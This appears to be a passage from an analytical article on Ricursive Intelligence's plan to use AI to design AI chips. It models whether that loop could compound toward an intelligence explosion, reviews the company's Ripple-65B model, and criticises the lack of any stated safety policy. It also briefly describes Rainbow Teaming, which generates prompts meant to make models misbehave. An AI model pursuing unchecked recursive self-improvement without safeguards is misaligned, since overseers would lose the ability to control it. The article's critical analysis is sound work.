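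Suppose design takes 18 months and everything afterwards takes 12, for a total of 30 months. If AI cuts design to one month, the project takes 13 months, which is 2.3 times faster. Design is 18 times faster, but the customer still has to wait for the factory and everything that follows.

| Design time | Time after tape-out | Total | Speed-up of whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 12 months | 30 months | none |
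| 9 months | 12 months | 21 months | 1.4 times |
| 1 month | 12 months | 13 months | 2.3 times |
| No time at all | 12 months | 12 months | 2.5 times |

Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law. Most of the benefit comes from the early cuts. Shortening design from 18 months to one saves 17 months, while shortening it further to one day saves only about one more. The slowest designs would gain the most. Cutting a three-year design to one month would make the whole project 3.7 times faster.

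AI can shorten some of the work after tape-out too. OpenAI says its models helped engineers get the first chips working and, within two months, adapt Jalapeño to three AI models outside the original production plan. But software can't do much to shorten the physical steps, such as building up layers on a wafer.

A single design error can also delay a chip by months and cost more than $10 million for another tape-out, according to Huxiu. If a second manufacturing run took six months, one serious error would extend the 13-month project to 19 months. A company that designs chips in weeks will therefore need verification at least as reliable as today's, and customers will probably want to see several working chips before they believe its claims.

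### Why a faster design would still matter

Companies can release new chips often even if each one takes years to design, because they can overlap projects. OpenAI said in August, before it had deployed its first chip, that its second-generation chip was "deep in development" and that a third was taking shape. If each project takes 30 months and a new team starts one every year, a new chip comes out every year. Large chip companies can afford several teams, so Ricursive would not necessarily help them release chips more often.

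Faster design could also produce chips that better suit current AI. In the 30-month project, engineers choose the architecture two and a half years before the chip goes into use. If design took one month, they would choose it 13 months before, when they know much more about the models it will run. Mirhoseini makes this argument about the mismatch between chips and AI methods, and it is a stronger reason for fast design than the number of releases.

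Jalapeño suggests that designing a chip around AI models makes it faster and more efficient at running them. In tests with three publicly available language models, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as the Nvidia systems OpenAI compared it with, and it completed requests 1.7 to 3.6 times faster. OpenAI didn't need to design the chip in weeks to achieve this, partly because it made the chip flexible enough for many kinds of language model. Flexibility is an alternative to faster design, because a chip that runs next year's models well doesn't need replacing as soon. Chips also stay in use for years, so even one that suits today's models perfectly will spend most of that time running later ones.

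Companies could also use faster tools to make better chips in the same time. Goldie said on the podcast that AlphaChip could produce many layouts with different trade-offs, each of which would have taken people weeks. An engineer could then compare, say, a faster layout with one that uses less power. A customer with 18 months to spare might use all of it to explore thousands of designs and choose the best one.

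## Would the loop compound, and where do the founders say it leads?

Mirhoseini argued on Sequoia Capital's podcast that faster chip design "bends the curve for our scaling law", so that each generation of AI arrives sooner and can help design the next generation of chips. She did not say how fast this would go. Radical Ventures, one of the company's investors, is bolder and promises "rapidly compounding performance gains".

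The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, retells the argument and notes that people now connect it mainly with AI that writes code. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has published on self-improving programs since 1987, argues in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026) that full recursive self-improvement will need self-improving hardware as well as code.

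### What the argument assumes

The claim that better design leads to more useful computing assumes that design is what limits computing. Goldie's GPU example supports that assumption, but AI companies can also run short of factory capacity, memory or electricity. A more efficient chip eases a shortage of electricity, but a better design doesn't help a customer who can't get the chip manufactured.

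More computing then has to produce better AI. Scaling laws say it does, but with steeply diminishing returns. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error falls with computing power C like this:

error ∝ C^−0.05

With 1.5 times the computing, the error falls by only about 2%, and halving it takes about a million times as much computing. Small reductions in error can bring large gains in what a model can do, so this doesn't refute the argument. But a chip that is 50% better can't be expected to produce AI that is 50% better. More computing also helps after training. In a May 2026 talk at Harvard (Kempner Institute, *Self-Improving AI*, 2026), Mirhoseini presented test-time scaling, which lets a trained model use more computing on each problem, as a new frontier for AI progress. Cheaper chips would make this more affordable.

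For the loop to compound, better AI must in turn design better chips. This is the least certain part, because Mirhoseini said that a big chunk of chip design has nothing to do with language or code. A stronger language model might write much better RTL and still be little help with placement.

For the loop to keep compounding, each round must also leave enough for the next one to improve. Some of the largest gains happen only once. A company that replaces general-purpose GPUs with a chip made for its own models may save a great deal, but its next chip will replace one that already suits those models.

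### How much faster turns would help

Invented numbers can show the effect of faster design separately from that of better chips. Suppose each generation of chips provides 1.5 times as much computing per dollar as the last. If a generation takes 30 months, including 18 for design, as in the earlier example, computing per dollar grows by about 18% a year, because 1.5^(12/30) is about 1.18. If AI cuts design to one month, and so the generation to 13, growth rises to about 45% a year. Over ten years, the slower schedule multiplies computing per dollar by about 5 and the faster one by about 40.

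Now suppose each improvement is half the one before, so that the generations bring gains of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on. The total can never pass about 2.4 times:

1.5 × 1.25 × 1.125 × 1.0625 × … ≈ 2.38

| Generations | Time at 30 months each | Time at 13 months each | Total gain if every generation adds 50% | Total gain if each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 years | 1.1 years | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
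| 2 | 5 years | 2.2 years | 2.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 4.3 years | 5.1 times | 2.2 times |
| 8 | 20 years | 8.7 years | 26 times | 2.4 times |

If the gains shrink this quickly, faster design only gets the company to the ceiling sooner. Gains that shrink more slowly could add up without limit, but growth would keep slowing instead of compounding.

Even if design took no time, the 12 months after tape-out would limit growth to 50% a year in this example. Once AI can design a chip in a month, any further acceleration has to come from larger improvements in each chip.

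The example favors fast design because it assumes that each generation brings a 1.5-fold improvement however long it takes. Part of the usual improvement comes from new manufacturing technology, which arrives every few years regardless of design speed. A team that finished a chip every 13 months would often have to get the whole gain from the design. The example also leaves out overlapping projects.

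Steady growth in computing per dollar would not prove that the loop works. Schmidhuber estimates that computing was about 100 million times more expensive in 1987 than it is today. That is a gain of roughly 60% per dollar each year, mostly from chips that people designed with conventional software. To demonstrate recursive self-improvement, Ricursive would have to show that a better AI designed the next chip better or faster than the previous AI would have.

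### Software, chips and factories

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, improves chip technology, or helps to produce more chips. They think any one of these loops could drive accelerating progress by itself. They estimate that effective computing could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching physical limits.

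Ricursive works only on the design part of the chip-technology loop. The Forethought paper offers some support for that choice, arguing that chips could keep AI progress accelerating even if software improvements levelled off. But it predicts that explosions that depend on hardware would start more gradually than one driven by software alone. It also predicts that they would involve more companies and countries, particularly if chip production is part of the loop, whereas a software explosion would by default concentrate power in one company or country.

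Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on how well research pays. Suppose AI does all the research on chips, so that doubling chip efficiency doubles the amount of research done each year, and suppose that

chip efficiency = (total research so far)^r

If r is greater than 1, doubling the total research more than doubles efficiency, and progress accelerates. If r is 1, growth is steady, and if r is less than 1, it slows down. This model leaves out the time the factory takes to make the chips, which delays every round. Ricursive has published no chip-design results that would let anyone estimate r for its methods.

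At least one measurement supports the software loop. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. Salvaggio reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". The estimate warrants caution because Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted what METR considered its most useful evidence. Still, investors would learn far more about Ricursive from a similar estimate for chip design than from AlphaChip's wire lengths.

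### Ripple-65B Preview

The company's most detailed public result so far is a language model, Ripple-65B Preview. TrustList's directory entry *Ripple-65B Preview* (2026) gives its release date as 4 November 2026 and its licence as Apache 2.0, which allows anyone to use and modify it. The model has 65 billion parameters (weights), and Ricursive trained it on 12 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

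Ripple scored 80.52 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Ricursive says this is the best result for an American model with downloadable weights, a category that excludes Chinese models and all closed ones. The runner-up, Reflection's Beam, scored almost the same, at 80.1. Ripple's score is more impressive for its size, because Beam has 501 billion parameters. Comparing models by size can mislead, though, because Ripple uses all its parameters for every token, while the mixture-of-experts design that Ricursive says other labs prefer uses only some of them.

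The whole project cost $32 million, including failed experiments. Ricursive says this is a tenth of what Beam cost, based on a report that Reflection had committed to spending $150 million a month on computing and Reflection's statement that Beam took eight weeks to train. That makes about $300 million, but only if Reflection spent the entire commitment on Beam. The $32 million figure is more useful than the comparison, since it means that a chip-design start-up can afford to train a competitive language model from scratch.

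Ricursive found much of the saving by testing changes on a "ladder" of small models before training the large one. It started from the recipe for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and added improvements one at a time. At 4 billion parameters, the final recipe matched the original's performance on code with up to 16 times less computing. With the invented numbers above, chips that improve by 1.5 times per generation would need almost seven generations to provide a 16-fold gain. That would take about 17 years at 30 months per generation, or seven and a half years at 13 months.

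This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of software. Several of the changes came from published papers, so Ricursive was partly catching up with what other labs knew. The last change was new training data with much more code, which naturally helps on a measure of coding. Ricursive expects the advantage to grow with larger models, but in its own tests, one change that worked well on the smallest models brought no improvement at 4 billion parameters, so the team dropped it. Even if the true gain was 4 times instead of 16, it would exceed the gain from three generations of chips in the example. For now, a company that wants better AI soon will probably get more from improving its training recipe than from waiting for a new chip.

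Ripple is also a partial example of co-design. Ricursive fitted the model to Nvidia's existing chips, partly by choosing a simple architecture, but the chips did not change to suit the model. Training used 40% of the chips' arithmetic capacity, without specially written low-level code. Ricursive writes that it built Ripple "to begin closing the loop", and a variant of the model works on chip design inside the company. No model has yet been trained on chips that Ricursive designed.

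The announcement describes experiments by Ricursive's own researchers, and it doesn't credit AI with designing Ripple either. Recursive, the company spelled with an "e", has gone further in using AI to build its coding model, Flint. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, credits much of the work to Recursive's own AI.

### Superintelligence and the world after it

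Ricursive Intelligence's founders make two separate claims about superintelligence in the company's launch release. Goldie said the company can "accelerate progress toward artificial superintelligence", meaning superintelligence would arrive earlier because Ricursive exists. Mirhoseini said its work would lead to "the silicon substrate that superintelligence will require", which could be true even if another company built the superintelligence and Ricursive had no effect on the date. A company that sets out to bring superintelligence forward has to explain why sooner is better, while a hardware supplier can plausibly leave its customers to answer most questions about what the AI does.

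The investors repeat the stronger claim. Sequoia Capital says on its page about the company that the loop is "recursively accelerating our path to artificial superintelligence", and Lightspeed uses almost the same words on its own page. The phrase probably came from Ricursive, because Lightspeed's version refers to Ricursive as "we".

The founders have said much less about what the world would be like afterwards. One of the podcast's hosts asked them to imagine a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Goldie took to mean AI at human level in everything. She suggested a company might have many employees who were "effectively a bunch of compute", and that eventually "maybe we can all take a vacation". Mirhoseini expected "extreme cases of productivity for every single human being" and far more economic value than is possible today, which she hoped people would share widely.

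The founders' answers don't fit together very well, though they were relaxed replies to a broad question and it would be unfair to treat them as a policy. If computing power does the employees' jobs, most people may have no work in which to be extremely productive, and whether they can afford a holiday depends on who owns the computers. The founders were also describing AI at human level, while the company's aim in its launch release is AI far beyond that.

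Div Garg doubts that anyone in the field can remove humans from the process any time soon. The New York Times story that The Star reprinted presents his doubt alongside AutoML, a 2017 Google system that learned to build other machine-learning algorithms. AI has therefore been improving AI for years without replacing the researchers. Garg also says such systems are good only at specific tasks, which is true of AlphaChip.

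His point now holds better for chips than for software. In the same story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped to have a system by autumn that could do the work of a less experienced researcher, and in September OpenAI said it had one. A less experienced researcher still has a supervisor, but AI is quickly getting closer to working without one. In chip design, people still choose what to build, sign off on a tape-out that costs millions, and run the factory. Goldie, who expects AI to make engineers more productive, doesn't seem to disagree about the near term. Ricursive could speed up the loop considerably with people still in it.

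### What the founders say about safety

The launch release, the January podcast and the Ripple announcement describe no safeguards for a self-improving system and no conditions under which the company would slow down or stop. The closest remark came on the podcast, where Mirhoseini said that good things will follow from AGI and that "if you are careful about it" everyone can share in the value. She was talking about who gets the benefits. The hosts did not ask whether anyone could control a superintelligence, which is also a concern for people who worry about it.

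Both founders have worked on using AI to help train AI. Goldie and Mirhoseini co-wrote *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 Anthropic paper on making a language model less harmful. In that method, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, then learns from an AI's judgements of which answers are better. Goldie was an early employee at Anthropic and helped to develop its Claude models, according to her speaker's biography for the RAISE Summit.

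Ricursive has less excuse for putting off a safety policy now that it has released Ripple, a general-purpose model that can operate a computer. Once people have downloaded the weights, Ricursive can't take them back. Delay might have been reasonable for a company with fewer than ten employees and no product, particularly if it planned to sell only software for laying out circuits. The announcement reports Ripple's coding score but no test of whether the model would help with a cyberattack.

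The founders could reasonably argue that their loop is safer than the software one. New software can run on a million machines the day it is finished, while a new chip has to pass through a factory, a test laboratory and a data centre, which gives people months to notice a problem. This argument doesn't appear in any of the three statements, and it fits poorly with a plan to make everything go faster. The delay also wouldn't protect anyone from a model like Ripple, which Ricursive improved through software.

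### Clune's reasons for going ahead

Jeff Clune, an AI researcher who co-founded Recursive, has answered the question that Ricursive's founders leave open. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he writes that he has thought about it for over a decade and lost sleep over it, and he gives three reasons for going ahead.

He expects superintelligence to do more good than harm. He says it could cure all diseases, create abundance without further damage to nature, and give everyone an excellent, almost free education. He accepts that there will be "massive disruption" and that societies will have to rethink how they distribute resources. But he doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is, so a reader can't tell whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

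Clune also believes that self-improving AI is inevitable, and that people who care about safety should therefore help build it. This is a reasonable argument for taking part if one more company barely changes when self-improving AI arrives. It is weaker if each new company makes the others hurry, because safety research then has less time to catch up. The argument would be especially hard for Ricursive to use, because the company has advertised that it will make self-improving AI arrive sooner.

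His last and most specific reason is that self-improving methods can search for an AI's faults automatically. Clune and his colleagues have built several that do. One of them, Rainbow Teaming, generates many different prompts designed to make a model misbehave, so that its developers can fix the weaknesses these expose. Clune has also written that such open-ended methods have a drawback, because their creativity can surprise the people who use them. A search that keeps finding new faults is valuable, but it can't show how many remain.

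Clune writes that Recursive will "prioritize safety and alignment" and will do more as the technology becomes more powerful. He doesn't say what discovery would make the company stop.
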